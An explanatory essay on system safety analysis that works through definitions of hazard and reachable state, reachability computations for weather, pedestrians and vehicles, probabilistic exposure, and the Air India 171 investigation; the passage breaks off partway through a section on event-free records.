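# Reachable states of the environment in safety analysis: telling the plausible from the likely, and normal operation from danger

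## The question and the terms it needs

System safety is the branch of engineering that tries to find out how a system such as an aircraft, a chemical plant or a railway could cause harm, and to prevent that harm. Much of the work is listing hazards, which are roughly conditions that can contribute to an accident. One common test for whether a condition belongs on the list is whether some state of the system's surroundings would turn that condition into an accident.

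Routine cruise in an airliner shows a problem with that test. A strong enough thunderstorm would destroy the aircraft, and storms of that strength occur, so under that test every flight is a hazard from takeoff to landing. Nobody in aviation uses the word that way, and listing "flying" as a hazard would not help anyone make flying safer. One could revise the test to count only weather that is likely enough, or to exempt whatever is part of using an aircraft as its designers intended. Distinguishing these two revisions requires fairly exact terms.

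### System, environment and boundary

Peter Ladkin (2017), in *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter of his textbook *Digital System Safety*, builds such terms from a few simple definitions. An object is anything that a noun reasonably denotes. A system is a collection of objects with behaviour, and engineers care mostly about the behaviour they designed. For the flight, the system is the aircraft and its crew. The environment is the collection of objects outside the system that have relations of concern with objects inside it. Ladkin distinguishes it from the world, which contains every outside object with any relation to the system. The thunderstorm, the terrain and the other traffic belong to the flight's environment. A fishing boat seven miles below belongs only to the world, because its distance from the aircraft is a relation, but not one that matters when analysing the cruise.

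The boundary between a system and its environment is a choice. In an earlier article, Ladkin (1998) explained that people who build something for a purpose usually put inside the boundary what they can more or less control, and leave outside what they cannot. He calls consistent use of this criterion the boundary assumption. His example is an airport in winter. Staff can clear snow, water and debris from a runway, and can send traffic elsewhere while they do it, so the condition of the runway belongs to the system. Nobody can do much about the weather, so the moving air through which aircraft land and depart belongs to the environment.

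The criterion is practical because engineers can redesign what lies inside the boundary. They have to accept what lies outside it and arrange the inside so that no damage results. For example, Ladkin observes that moving a mountain is considerably harder than building an aircraft that predicts a collision with it and climbs over it.

The system can include more than the aircraft, though. Ladkin counts the pilot as part of it, along with the regulations that require the pilot to check before takeoff that the aircraft can climb clear of obstacles. The same object can also be part of the system in one analysis and part of the environment in another, so an analyst has to specify the system before asking what its environment might do. Snow on the runway, for example, is inside the airport's boundary, but a crew on final approach cannot clear it, so it is part of the environment in an analysis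 of that aircraft.

### States, events and harm

*Definitions and Terminology* defines the state of a collection of objects as the complete collection of their properties and their relations to each other. No engineer could write down a complete state, so in practice people work with a relative state, which covers only the properties and relations they have selected. For the aircraft, these might be altitude, airspeed and heading; for the environment, the position and strength of each storm. The joint state covers both the aircraft and the environment, including relations between them, such as the distance from the aircraft to the nearest storm. The crew cannot move the storm, but they can change that distance, so they have some control over whether they encounter it.

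Selecting the properties takes some skill, because storms change from minute to minute. Hail the size of golf balls falls and then stops, and a microburst (a violent local downdraught) is over almost as soon as it starts. Aviation deals with this by sorting storms into numbered levels. Crews should watch a Level 3 storm closely and avoid Levels 4 and 5. Ladkin points out that a storm remains at Level 5 through both the hail and the lulls, so "a Level 5 storm lies across the route" describes a state that lasts long enough to act on.

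An event is a change of state, which Ladkin identifies with an ordered pair of the state before and the state after. He recalls an accident at Dallas–Fort Worth in the 1980s, in which a storm on the approach path grew from Level 2 to Level 4 while a weather observer was briefly away, and a Delta L-1011 flew into it and crashed. For the storm, the event is the pair (Level 2, Level 4). Behaviour is a finite or infinite sequence of events in time. It can be joint, as with the storm's growth and the aircraft's approach, which are parts of one joint behaviour.

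One event can fit many descriptions. *Safety Culture redux (David Green)* (Squair, 2018) reproduces a mailing-list exchange in which one member cited a vocabulary that defines an incident as any difference between the observed and the expected result. Ladkin objected that, under this definition, two people who pick out different aspects of one mishap are talking about two different incidents. Likewise, "routine cruise" and "flight through air that may contain storms" can describe the same state of an aircraft, and whether that state is a hazard should not depend on which description the analyst prefers.

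Harm covers injuries and deaths, damage to property and the natural environment, and any other loss that regulators or stakeholders consider detrimental. An accident is an event that causes harm, usually significant harm, whether or not a part failed first. The breakup of an aircraft in turbulence is plainly an accident, but hardly anyone would report turbulence that only spills coffee on a laptop as one, even though it does some harm.

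Risk, finally, is the expected value of the severity of harm, a definition Ladkin takes from a paper that Abraham De Moivre published in 1711. Suppose a flight can end in one of several mutually exclusive ways, where outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and severity *sᵢ*. Then

risk = *p₁s₁* + *p₂s₂* + … + *pₙsₙ*

If every loss counts as one unit and every other outcome as zero, the sum equals the probability of loss. Ladkin cites a figure of about 1 in 4.5 million for a passenger's chance of dying per flight, from a study of a certain group of airlines done some twenty years before his chapter. If one death is the unit, that figure is the passenger's risk. It already includes fatal storms, weighted by how rarely an airliner meets one.

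In this definition, Ladkin allows harm to be given as a list, with separate entries for deaths, property, ecosystems and so on, which need not be combined into a single total. *Proposed new definitions for safety* (2024), a blog post reporting the results of a workshop at Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, defines risk more loosely, as a "combination" of the probability of a loss, or pattern of losses, and its importance to stakeholders. Both definitions include probability in risk, but a definition of hazard need not include it, and this is the source of the difficulty in the airliner example.

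### The gloss on "reachable state"

Ladkin himself defines a hazard in terms of risk, as a phenomenon (a state, event or process) of the system, its environment or both that substantially raises risk while an accident is still not certain. In a commentary on this entry, he records a variation in which a system hazard is a phenomenon of the system that, together with some reachable state of the environment, is a sufficient cause of an accident. He explains a reachable state as "a state which can plausibly occur, although its occurrence is not necessarily likely".

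The airliner example comes from the same commentary, where Ladkin writes that the variation, as it stands, would make even the routine flight of a commercial aircraft a hazard, because flying into a strong enough convective storm would cause a loss of control. His wording is a little loose, since he calls flying into the storm a "reachable state of the environment" when it involves both the aircraft and the storm. The example still works if the environmental state is a strong enough storm across the route and the system state is cruising along that route. If neither changes, the two are sufficient for the accident. What else the variation would count as a hazard depends on its exact wording and on how it differs from the alternatives.

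Ladkin had already written about the storm in 1998, when he examined a definition from Nancy Leveson's *Safeware* (1995). It defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads inevitably to an accident when certain other conditions hold in the environment. One of his examples was an aircraft in cloud with embedded thunderstorms. The hazard was flying through such cloud rather than clear of it, so the example did not concern aircraft in open sky. By the time of the textbook, the worry had extended to flight in general, and "reachable" had been added as a condition on the environment.

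The wording is hard to date exactly and may well be older than the book. RVS, Ladkin's research group in Bielefeld, dates the book to 11 December 2017 in its publication list, and eight days later Ladkin (2017), in *Textbook*, told a system safety mailing list that a draft was available. But RVS had released a draft of a forerunner in 2011, and in the 2018 exchange Ladkin recommended "as usual" a separate glossary of safety terms.

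It leaves two questions open, the first of which is what makes a state reachable, if not its likelihood. The answer depends entirely on the word "plausibly", which Ladkin does not define, because his policy in the chapter is to leave commonplace words with their commonplace meanings. In common use, however, "plausible" is close in meaning to "likely". Ladkin (2025) groups the two words together in *A Tutorial on Varieties of Possibility Analysis*, where he complains that accident analysts like to sort explanations into the likely, the unlikely and the plausible, and that they reach very different results with few ways to compare them. He would rather they enumerated the possibilities first. A formal model offers a stricter sense of "reachable", in which a state is reachable if some permitted sequence of changes leads to it, so nobody has to judge plausibility once the model is fixed.

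In *What is System Safety?* (2017), the opening chapter of the textbook, Ladkin separates hazard analysis, which identifies what can happen and how bad it would be, from risk analysis, which estimates how likely it is. Hazard analysis comes first, so analysts don't yet have likelihoods when they list what can happen, and they need some other reason for leaving things off the list.

The other question is how to exclude states that belong to normal operation. Ladkin requires a refined definition to leave out states that operating the system as intended inevitably causes. He must mean states such as being airborne, not the storm, which operating an aircraft does not cause and no operator intends.

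Exempting all normal operation would still go too far. If a car is travelling at a normal speed and something moves into its path, Ladkin counts the collision as an accident of normal operation. A car going too fast for the conditions is a hazard even though every part of it works. A hazard can also arise while an aircraft is not in use. Ladkin notes in the tutorial that in some regions insects quickly build nests in the pitot tubes of parked aircraft, which supply measurements essential to safe flight. He leaves an adequate refinement of the definition as "a matter for further research".

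### Conceivable, reachable, likely, dangerous

Arguments about the airliner tend to slide between four descriptions of a state of its environment.

A state is conceivable if the analyst can describe it without contradiction. A mountain peak straight ahead of an aircraft at a true altitude of 35,000 feet is conceivable but not reachable, because no mountain on Earth is 30,000 feet high.

An analyst can describe only what the vocabulary has terms for. In the 2025 tutorial, Ladkin discusses an analysis of a single-track railway, with terms for trains, for blocks (the sections into which railways divide a line) and for whether a train is in a block. With so few terms, an analyst can sometimes list every possible situation and prove the list complete. But the language has no words for a tree that has fallen across the track or a load that a helicopter drops on it, though both can happen. The vocabulary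 must therefore be rich enough before an analyst can assume that every reachable situation is also conceivable.

A storm across the route, strong enough to upset the aircraft, is reachable because the atmosphere produces such storms and nothing keeps them off the airways. But it is not likely on a given flight. A state is likely if its probability over a stated period exceeds a stated threshold, and the word means very little unless both are given. For example, with a threshold of one in ten, some light turbulence is likely during a ten-hour flight.

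A state of the environment is dangerous if, combined with a given state of the system, it would cause an accident. The Himalayas are dangerous to an aircraft below 28,000 feet, which in some places cannot avoid an obstacle, but harmless to the same aircraft at 35,000 feet. Danger in this sense depends on both the environment and the system. It does not indicate how probable the state of the environment is, since the mountains are certain to be there in both cases.

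For an airliner cruising at 35,000 feet, on one flight, the examples come out as follows.

| State of the environment | Conceivable | Reachable | Likely | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mountain peak at 35,000 feet on the route | yes | no | no | yes |
| A storm on the route strong enough to upset the aircraft | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Light turbulence | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The Himalayas beneath the route | yes | yes | yes | no, but yes in places below 28,000 feet |

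A likely state is always reachable, since anything with a substantial probability can plausibly occur, but some reachable states, such as the storm, are not likely. The variation that Ladkin records requires only that a state be both reachable and dangerous. The storm is both, so the cruise counts as a hazard despite the "no" in the "likely" column.

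## What makes a state reachable

Calling the storm on the airliner's route reachable is a judgement of plausibility, and two analysts who disagreed would have no procedure for settling it. The formal sense comes from computer science and control engineering, where a state is reachable if permitted changes can lead to it from an initial state. Analysts can decide this by a procedure that needs a set of states, a choice of initial states, and a list of permitted changes.

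This definition does not involve probability. It still involves plausibility, but the analyst uses it to decide which changes to permit rather than to judge each state separately. A machine's design mostly determines which changes to permit, but someone has to choose them for weather or pedestrians.

### Searching forward and backward

For a model with finitely many states, the procedure is simple. Start with the initial states. Add all their successors, meaning the states one permitted change away. Then add the successors of those, and continue until a round adds nothing new. If *I* is the set of initial states and Post(*S*) is the set of all successors of states in *S*, the rounds are

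*R₀* = *I*

*Rₙ₊₁* = *Rₙ* ∪ Post(*Rₙ*)

and the procedure stops when *Rₙ₊₁* = *Rₙ*. It has to stop at some point, because every round before the last adds at least one state and there are only finitely many to add.

A deliberately crude model of the air on one stretch of an airway might have four states: clear, Level 2 storm, Level 4 storm and volcanic ash. The initial state is clear, and the analyst permits five changes. Clear air can develop a Level 2 storm, which can die away to leave clear air or grow to Level 4. A Level 4 storm can weaken to Level 2, and ash can disperse to leave clear air.

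| Round | Forward from clear air | Backward from a Level 4 storm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | clear | Level 4 |
| 1 | clear, Level 2 | Level 4, Level 2 |
| 2 | clear, Level 2, Level 4 | Level 4, Level 2, clear |
| 3 | nothing new | Level 4, Level 2, clear, ash |
| 4 | | nothing new |

The forward search never reaches ash because the analyst allowed ash to disperse but left out eruptions. The result is therefore not evidence about volcanoes. Adding one permitted change, from clear to ash, makes all four states reachable.

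The backward search starts from the Level 4 storm and adds predecessors instead of successors. In round 2 it reaches clear air, the initial state, so the storm is reachable and the analyst could stop there. One more round adds ash, which can turn into clear air and then into a storm. The backward reachable set includes ash, which the forward search never found, because it contains every state from which a Level 4 storm could follow, whether or not the air could ever get into that state.

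A system with four states is easy to search in either direction. But two communicating programs with 100 states each, and two messages of ten possible types in transit in each direction, already have 100 × 100 × 10² × 10², or 100 million, joint states. Neogi's doctoral thesis under Leveson at MIT, *Hazard Elimination Using Backwards Reachability Techniques in Discrete and Hybrid Models* (2002), therefore avoids building either set in full. She starts from a hazardous state and steps backward only as far as the first critical state, a low-risk state that can lead either to the hazardous state or to another low-risk one. The designer then removes the change that leads toward the hazardous state.

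Her simplest illustration is a gambler who bets a dollar per coin flip against a bank. The bank's ruin is reachable no matter how rich it is, because a long enough run of heads will produce it, however unlikely that run is. With one dollar left, the bank is one flip from ruin but could still recover, so that is the critical state. A real bank would want a margin, and Neogi suggests it might treat anything below $100 as already hazardous.

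The method is conservative, as she acknowledges, because a designer may block a path to a hazardous state that the system could never have reached from its initial state. She argues that this does no harm and may even protect against unforeseen faults. She demonstrated the method on a model of an aircraft's altitude switch, and her argument seems right for that case. But a designer can only remove changes inside the system boundary, and a storm's growth from Level 2 to Level 4 lies outside it. A crew can still remove a change in the joint state by not flying towards a storm that might grow, unless they are already too close to avoid it.

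### A pedestrian, three seconds from now

Positions on a street are continuous, so nobody can list them one by one, but the same construction works. Suppose a pedestrian stands at a known point on open ground and can move in any direction at up to 2 m/s. After one second they could be anywhere within 2 m of that point. From wherever they are, they can move up to another 2 m each second, so they could be anywhere within 4 m after two seconds and within 6 m after three. The reachable set at three seconds is a disc with an area of π × 6², or about 113 square metres.

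If the same pedestrian can run at 7 m/s, the radius is 21 m and the area about 1,385 square metres, roughly twelve times as much. Suppose an automated car will pass 10 m from where the pedestrian is standing. The pedestrian could be in front of the car three seconds from now under the 7 m/s limit, but not under the 2 m/s limit. Both calculations are correct, but we cannot tell from geometry whether this pedestrian might walk briskly, at 2 m/s, or run fast, at 7 m/s.

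Which states are reachable also depends on the initial states. If the car's sensors locate the pedestrian only to within half a metre, the search starts from a small disc instead of a point. The 6 m radius becomes 6.5 m, and the area grows to about 133 square metres.

Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, give the general form. They write a pedestrian's position one time step ahead as

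*x*(*k*+1) = *A* *x*(*k*) + *B* *u*(*k*) + *w*(*k*)

where *x* is the position, *u* the velocity and *w* a disturbance, while the matrices *A* and *B* determine how the current position and velocity carry over into the next position. The reachable set after *N* steps contains every position that some combination of an allowed starting point, allowed velocities and allowed disturbances would produce. In the disc example, *A* leaves the position as it is, *B* multiplies the velocity by the length of the time step, and *w* is zero. For real pedestrians, Söderlund and colleagues treat *A* and *B* as unknown. They note that there is no consensus on how to model people in traffic and all the different ways they behave.

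### Over-approximation

Exact reachable sets often have awkward shapes, so engineers compute a simpler shape, called an over-approximation, that is certain to contain the exact set. Engineers using it may get false alarms, but they will not miss a collision that the model permits. For the pedestrian limited to 2 m/s, a square with 12 m sides contains the whole disc and has about 27% more area. If the car's path misses the square, it also misses the disc, so the car is safe. If the path clips a corner of the square, the result is inconclusive, because the corners are about 8.5 m from the pedestrian, who can cover only 6 m.

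Söderlund and colleagues estimate reachable sets for pedestrians from recorded walks, which they cut into short pieces and label by behaviour. To predict a given pedestrian, their algorithm uses only the pieces with the same label, a starting point in the region where the pedestrian might be, and a similar heading. On a public data set of real pedestrians, the resulting sets were smaller than those computed from all the data. They also prove that the computed set contains the exact one. The proof assumes that the equation above has the right form, that the disturbances stay within their stated bounds, that the labels are correct, and that the recorded velocities include the extremes of what the pedestrian might do. If nobody in the recordings sprinted, a pedestrian who does sprint can leave the computed set without contradicting the theorem, because the last assumption fails.

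*Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) compares computed reachable sets with the motion of a real car, looking up to three seconds ahead. The sets contained the car's actual position at about 92% of time steps in the worst case, which had the smallest assumed starting region and the longest look-ahead, and at about 99% in the best. A true over-approximation would have contained it at every time step, so either the starting region was too small or the equations of motion did not quite fit the car. A car is also an easy case, because people designed it and the mechanics of its steering and brakes are well understood.

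### Assuming that other drivers obey the law

Over-approximation also creates a problem that Neogi's altitude switch did not have: a car that avoids every position other road users could reach may be unable to move. Da (2022), in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, gives the example of an automated car overtaking a slower vehicle in the next lane. The slower vehicle might change lanes, and it might speed up or brake, so within a few seconds its reachable set fills both lanes. The automated car then has to brake and stay behind it, even though they are in different lanes. Given enough time, the reachable set will block any route forward.

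The usual remedy is to permit fewer changes. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compute the states that their one-tenth-scale racing car could enter, and hand control to a safety controller if these overlap with an obstacle. They point out that such an analysis can cover every starting condition and disturbance that the model allows, which no finite number of simulations can do. But they make a particularly strong assumption about an opposing car, that it will hold its speed and direction over the short look-ahead, so the analysis considers only one possible path for that car.

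A milder assumption is that other road users obey traffic law. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a prediction tool from the Technical University of Munich, covers full acceleration, full braking and arbitrary lane changes, as far as physics and the traffic rules allow. If a sign forbids overtaking, removing the opposite lane from a finished reachable set is not enough, because the set may still contain positions that a driver could only have reached by overtaking a moment earlier. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) includes a no-passing example and contrasts this naive removal with a computation of all legal behaviour over time.

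The smaller set gives a weaker guarantee. According to Da, a planner that avoids only the lawful positions of other vehicles cannot promise to avoid collisions, only to avoid being at fault in one. That may be enough for a court or an insurer, but in safety analysis a harmful collision is an accident whoever caused it. An illegal overtake is still reachable in the ordinary sense of the word, since most drivers have seen one.

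CommonRoad partly addresses this problem by dropping the assumption for an individual road user as soon as it detects a violation. That road user's set then grows, and the area in which the automated car may drive shrinks. Koschi, Pek and colleagues (2018), in *Set-based prediction of pedestrians in urban environments considering formalized traffic rules*, adapt their constraints in a similar way, because pedestrians often ignore the rules. This helps once someone has stepped off the kerb at the wrong place, but it helps less just before that, when the car is still relying on an assumption that is about to fail.

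Some assumptions enlarge the set instead. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) adds initial states for road users whom the sensors cannot see, such as a cyclist behind a parked van. The prediction contains all "acceptable" behaviour of visible and hidden road users, which is again narrower than all possible behaviour.

Da argues that much of the difficulty comes from avoiding all the reachable positions at once. The slow vehicle can move into either lane, so both lanes belong to its reachable set, but it cannot block both at the same time. The set does not record which positions exclude each other. Da therefore plans a response to each possible future, but requires the car to act the same way in any two futures until its sensors could have detected a difference between them. He proves that a car following such a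 strategy avoids collisions if the actual future is one it considered, and he tests such an algorithm in simulation. He concedes that if the sensors fail just after the car has made a plan, only a path that avoids the whole reachable set is safe.

Airline crews rely on the same kind of reaction. Storms could develop at many places along a long route, and a crew that had to avoid all those places in advance could not fly it. The crew only needs to be able to turn in time once radar shows where the storms are.

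### What an environment permits

An engineer can look up the permitted changes of an altitude switch in its specification. The sky and a crowded street have no specification, so the analyst has to list their possible changes and can easily leave some out.

Ladkin describes a small failure of this kind in Kirchdornberg, the district of Bielefeld where he lives. In a severe rainstorm on 6 August 2023, two places flooded that were not marked on the city's map of areas likely to flood. The point where the village's streams meet was marked, but the water there stayed within the banks because most of it had backed up at the entrance to a culvert upstream. The map also marks an alley beside his building. Water running down the road would have to make a right-angled turn to enter the alley, which it never does, though it might if debris or a stranded car blocked the road. Ladkin blames the misleading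 map on a failure to consider possibilities. In terms of reachability, the mapmakers had left out some permitted changes, such as a culvert backing up.

Which changes to permit depends partly on what "possible" means. Logical possibility is as weak a condition as conceivability. A pedestrian covering 100 m in three seconds is logically possible but physically impossible, because nobody can run at 33 m/s. In a third sense, a change is possible given what is known if nothing the analyst has established about this place and time rules it out. A pedestrian behind a high, locked fence may be physically able to run at 7 m/s, but an analyst who knows about the fence can rule out their being in the road within three seconds.

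Hazard analysis mostly starts from what is physically possible and uses local knowledge to rule some of it out. How much to rule out depends on the purpose of the analysis. If radar shows no storm clouds for 300 km ahead, a crew can reasonably ignore the possibility of a violent storm for the next few minutes. The engineers who certify the aircraft type have to consider such a storm, because airlines will fly the type for decades in weather nobody can predict. The storm is reachable for the aircraft type but not for the next few minutes of that flight. An analysis that calls a state "reachable" should therefore specify a place and period, much as it would for "likely", but it doesn't have to set a probability threshold.

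### Listing every possibility

In his 2025 tutorial, Ladkin proposes a more orderly way to list the possibilities, which he calls possibility analysis. The analyst first chooses a vocabulary in which the possibilities form a finite list short enough for people to survey, and then shows that the list includes everything the vocabulary can express. Ladkin has met engineers who think one or the other task is impossible. He firmly disagrees, but grants that neither is easy. He does not accept the common advice to "brainstorm" as a method. He says the international standard for analysing failure modes (the ways a system can fail) gives no guidance on either task, and he tried unsuccessfully to persuade the committee that writes it to add some.

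His railway example rests on a 2009 case study. Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin, in *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, analysed lightly used single-track lines in Germany that have no signals. A human dispatcher exchanges messages with the train crews and makes sure that a block is free before letting a train enter it. The first vocabulary has only two kinds of object, vehicles and blocks, and three relations between them:

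- the train is in the block;
- the train may occupy the block under central responsibility, which is the normal case;
- the train may occupy the block under local responsibility, which is a special case.

From these terms they formed 256 statements, which they reduced to a couple of dozen that differ in meaning. Six of those are safety requirements. One, for example, is that if a train is in a block, no other train may occupy it under central responsibility. (Another of the six, as printed, already follows from one of the rest.)

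This world is small enough to check by hand. With two trains, one block and three yes-or-no facts per train, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, of which 13 meet the safety requirements. If one train has central permission for the block, the other must have no permission and be elsewhere. That allows four combinations, since either train can have the permission and that train can be inside or outside the block. If neither has central permission, each train can independently be outside without permission, outside with local permission, or inside with local permission, which gives another nine combinations. In one of these nine, both trains are in the block together under local responsibility, a specially controlled exception of the sort that railways allow.

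None of the 64 combinations includes the helicopter's load. The proof of completeness still holds, because it covers only what the vocabulary can express. Ladkin thinks this is an effective limit for many engineering tasks, since rail engineers do not plan helicopter flights. He adds that rail and aviation engineers might have reason to consult each other if there were a heliport at a railway station.

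### The Air India accident

Before an accident, possibilities are events that could still happen. Afterwards, events are "possible" only because investigators do not yet know what occurred. Ladkin sorts the items in an investigation into four lists: facts, which are beyond dispute; hypotheses, which have some evidence in their favour; exclusions, which did not happen; and possibilities, which are the different ways a given item could have come about. Each entry includes its evidence and reasoning, so a hypothesis cannot become a fact merely because many people repeat it.

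Ladkin's worked example is Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 that crashed just after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025. The Indian authorities gave its maximum height as 625 ft, but video showed it climbing about one and a quarter wingspans, or roughly 250 ft. Ladkin infers that the larger figure came from the aircraft's own transmissions, which give altitude above sea level for a standard atmosphere. Subtracting 390 ft for that day's air pressure and 190 ft for the airport's elevation leaves only 45 ft above the ground, so the transmission did not record the highest point. He therefore accepted 250 ft as a fact. He excluded a bird strike because searchers found no remains on the runway and the video showed no smoke or flame from the engines. Many observers believed that an emergency turbine had deployed, which would indicate an electrical failure. Some analysts already treated the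 deployment as a fact, but Ladkin kept it as a hypothesis.

He reasoned that the aircraft lacked thrust, lift or both, because it did not sustain a climb. It would have lacked lift only if it was too slow or its flaps and slats (the movable surfaces that increase lift) were wrongly set. But the takeoff roll looked normal and photographs of the wreckage showed these surfaces extended, which left a lack of thrust as the explanation. A colleague calculated that the aircraft could not have coasted up to 250 ft on its speed alone, so the engines must have been producing thrust at lift-off and lost it soon afterwards. The digital engine controllers could have cut thrust in response to the thrust levers, the fuel cut-off switches or the fire switches, or spontaneously.

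In a preliminary report in July 2025, investigators stated that both fuel switches had gone to cut-off within a second of each other, almost immediately after lift-off. Ladkin then replaced the list with a single fact, that the crew had operated the switches. He lists three possible reasons why they did so and doubts that anyone can rigorously support one of them.

That replacement depends on judging that only crew action could have produced the recorded signal. Ladkin judges this to be so because the signal paths to the two engines are separate, and he can see no way for the engines and the flight recorder all to have registered a cut-off while the switches stayed at "run". Another analyst might keep crew action among the hypotheses until someone showed that this was impossible. Ladkin allows for such disagreements, and the lists are worth keeping partly because they make it easy to find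 the entry on which two analysts differ.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

Completeness relative to a vocabulary is more useful if the vocabulary can grow, as the railway vocabulary does. Stuphorn and colleagues refine it in stages, defining each old term using new ones, until they reach program code for the dispatching messages. At the second refinement they add a relation meaning that no obstructions are known between one station and the next. A fallen tree that somebody has reported, or a load dropped by a helicopter, would presumably count as a known obstruction. The vocabulary now covers more than the first 64 combinations did, but it still cannot describe the tree falling, or a tree on the line that nobody has noticed.

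A broad term like "obstruction" covers cases that nobody has listed but loses detail, much like the square drawn around the pedestrian's disc. An analyst could make any list complete by adding "anything else that blocks the line", but that entry would not help an engineer decide whether to cut back trees or talk to helicopter operators.

The same paper also contains a rare measurement of how much a first vocabulary misses. In another case study, of the communication network inside a car, Stuphorn and colleagues began with 14 terms and combined each with 13 guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late", to suggest ways something could go wrong. Of the 182 combinations, 59 made sense. As they wrote the deviations out more formally, they needed more terms. The first vocabulary could express only about 32% of the deviations they had identified, the second about 84%, and the third, with 54 terms,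 about 95%. These figures cover only the deviations the team had identified, so they don't show how many it missed.

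## How a reachable state can be improbable, and whether its likelihood can be judged

A forward search treats a permitted change the same way whether it happens every afternoon or once a century. To work out how likely a reachable state is, an analyst has to assign a probability to each change.

### Adding up paths

This example returns to the crude model of the airway, with one step per hour and invented figures. Clear air develops a Level 2 storm in 1% of hours and otherwise stays clear. A Level 2 storm dies away in 50% of hours, grows to Level 4 in 1%, and stays at Level 2 in the other 49%.

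The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its changes. The shortest path from clear air to a Level 4 storm takes two hours and has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Two other paths first reach Level 4 in the third hour. Either the air stays clear for an hour before the storm develops (0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000099), or the storm spends an extra hour at Level 2 (0.01 × 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.000049). The probability of a Level 4 storm within three hours is the sum of all three, about 0.00025. Within ten hours it is about 0.0016, and the average wait for a Level 4 storm is 5,200 hours, or roughly seven months.

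Reachability depends only on whether at least one such path exists. If the analyst gives a Level 2 storm a one-in-a-million chance of growing instead of 1%, the reachable set stays the same, but the ten-hour probability falls by a factor of about ten thousand. Omitting a path doesn't affect whether the analysis finds a state reachable if another path leads there, but it makes the likelihood estimate too low by the missing path's probability, assuming the other paths are estimated correctly.

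If every permitted change in a finite model has a positive probability, a state is reachable within a limited period exactly when its probability of occurring in that period is above zero. Over an unlimited period, a permitted outcome can have probability zero. For example, a fair coin could land heads on every toss forever, because heads is possible on each toss. But the probability of *n* heads in a row is (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the probability of an endless run is zero.

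In Neogi's gambler example, the length of play can greatly change the probability that the bank goes broke. The bank starts with $100 and the gambler has unlimited credit. The bank can go broke within 100 flips only if it loses every one, which has a probability of about 8 in 10³¹. If play never stops, the bank goes broke with probability one, and its survival is permitted but has probability zero.

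### Exposure

Real systems operate for long periods without operating forever, and there are often many copies of them. If an event has probability *p* in each hour, and the hours are independent, then it stays away for *n* hours with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it occurs at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For an event with a probability of one in a million per hour, this gives:

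| Exposure | Hours | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| One long flight | 10 | 0.001% |
| One aircraft over its service life | 60,000 | 6% |
| A million hours | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| A fleet of 1,000 aircraft for a year, at 3,000 hours each | 3,000,000 | 95% |

Such an event happens once every million hours on average, but the chance of at least one in a given million hours is only 63%, because some million-hour periods contain two or more and others contain none.

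A captain might reasonably call this event very unlikely while the fleet manager expects about three a year, and they would not be disagreeing. A claim that an event is unlikely therefore needs to specify the number of units it covers, as well as a period and a threshold. For example, the old figure for a passenger's chance of dying on a flight is 1 in 4.5 million. That risk is negligible to the passenger, but at that rate about 220 passengers would die in a billion passenger journeys.

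The formula assumes that encounters are independent, which is often untrue for weather. Twenty aircraft flying the same route on the same afternoon face the same storm. For a given average rate of encounters, such clustering makes the chance of at least one encounter lower than the formula gives, but raises the chance of several at once.

### When some choices have no probability

An analyst may be able to estimate how often storms develop without knowing how a crew will choose between two routes. Suppose the chance of meeting a severe storm is 0.001 on the northern route and 0.02 on the southern one. The analyst can then say only that the crew's chance of meeting one is between 0.001 and 0.02. Assuming that the crew picks each route half the time would give a single number, but nothing supports that assumption.

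A Markov decision process is a model that combines probabilities with open choices. Software can search through every way of making those choices and compute the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching a given state.

*Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (Päßler, ter Beek and colleagues, 2023) models an underwater robot that looks for a pipeline on the seabed and then follows it. Each step represents a minute. When the robot searches from high up, it finds the pipeline in 59% of steps, keeps searching in 40%, and suffers a thruster failure in 1%. Thruster failures are more common lower down, where seaweed can wrap around the thrusters. The robot's control software picks one of the altitudes that the water's visibility allows, and the model gives no probability for this choice. The robot can recover from thruster failures, but the analysis treats them as a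 threat because a strong current might push the robot into a rock before it recovers.

Päßler and colleagues compared a North Sea mission, with murky water and 10 metres of pipeline to inspect, to a Caribbean mission, with clearer water and 30 metres of pipeline. The highest probability of passing from a safe state to an unsafe one grew with the number of steps, levelling off near 0.37 after about 42 steps in the North Sea and near 0.69 after about 76 steps in the Caribbean.

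Much of the difference arises because a longer distance gives the thrusters more chances to fail. While the robot follows the pipeline normally, it advances a metre in 90% of steps, loses the pipeline in 7%, and has a thruster failure in 3%. Ignoring searches, the chance of a failure before completing each metre is about 3.2%. This compounds to about 28% over 10 metres and 63% over 30, and failures during searches can account for most of the rest.

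The figure of 0.37 is the worst result that any way of choosing altitudes could produce, so a sensible controller might do better. The lowest probability of staying in safe states for the whole mission was 0.65 in the North Sea and 0.32 in the Caribbean, which implies failure probabilities of at most 0.35 and 0.68. These are slightly below the figures above, presumably because they apply to a robot starting its mission, while the earlier figures apply to a robot in the worst safe state it could be in.

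Sometimes the highest and lowest values are too far apart to be very useful. Depending on the controller's choices, the expected length of the mission ranged from 24 to 32 minutes in the North Sea and from 56 minutes to almost 22 hours in the Caribbean. One likely reason is that in clear water a bad controller can keep changing altitude instead of searching. Päßler and colleagues call their model highly simplified and say that analysing a real robot would need real data and expert advice, particularly for the probabilities.

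### What an event-free record can show

The obvious source for such probabilities is experience. For rare events, though, experience consists mostly of hours in which nothing happened.

Hours without an event still provide some information about its rate. If the true rate is *p* per hour, the chance of no event in *n* hours is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* = ln 20, or about 3. The upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would give no event in *n* hours less than 5% of the time. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

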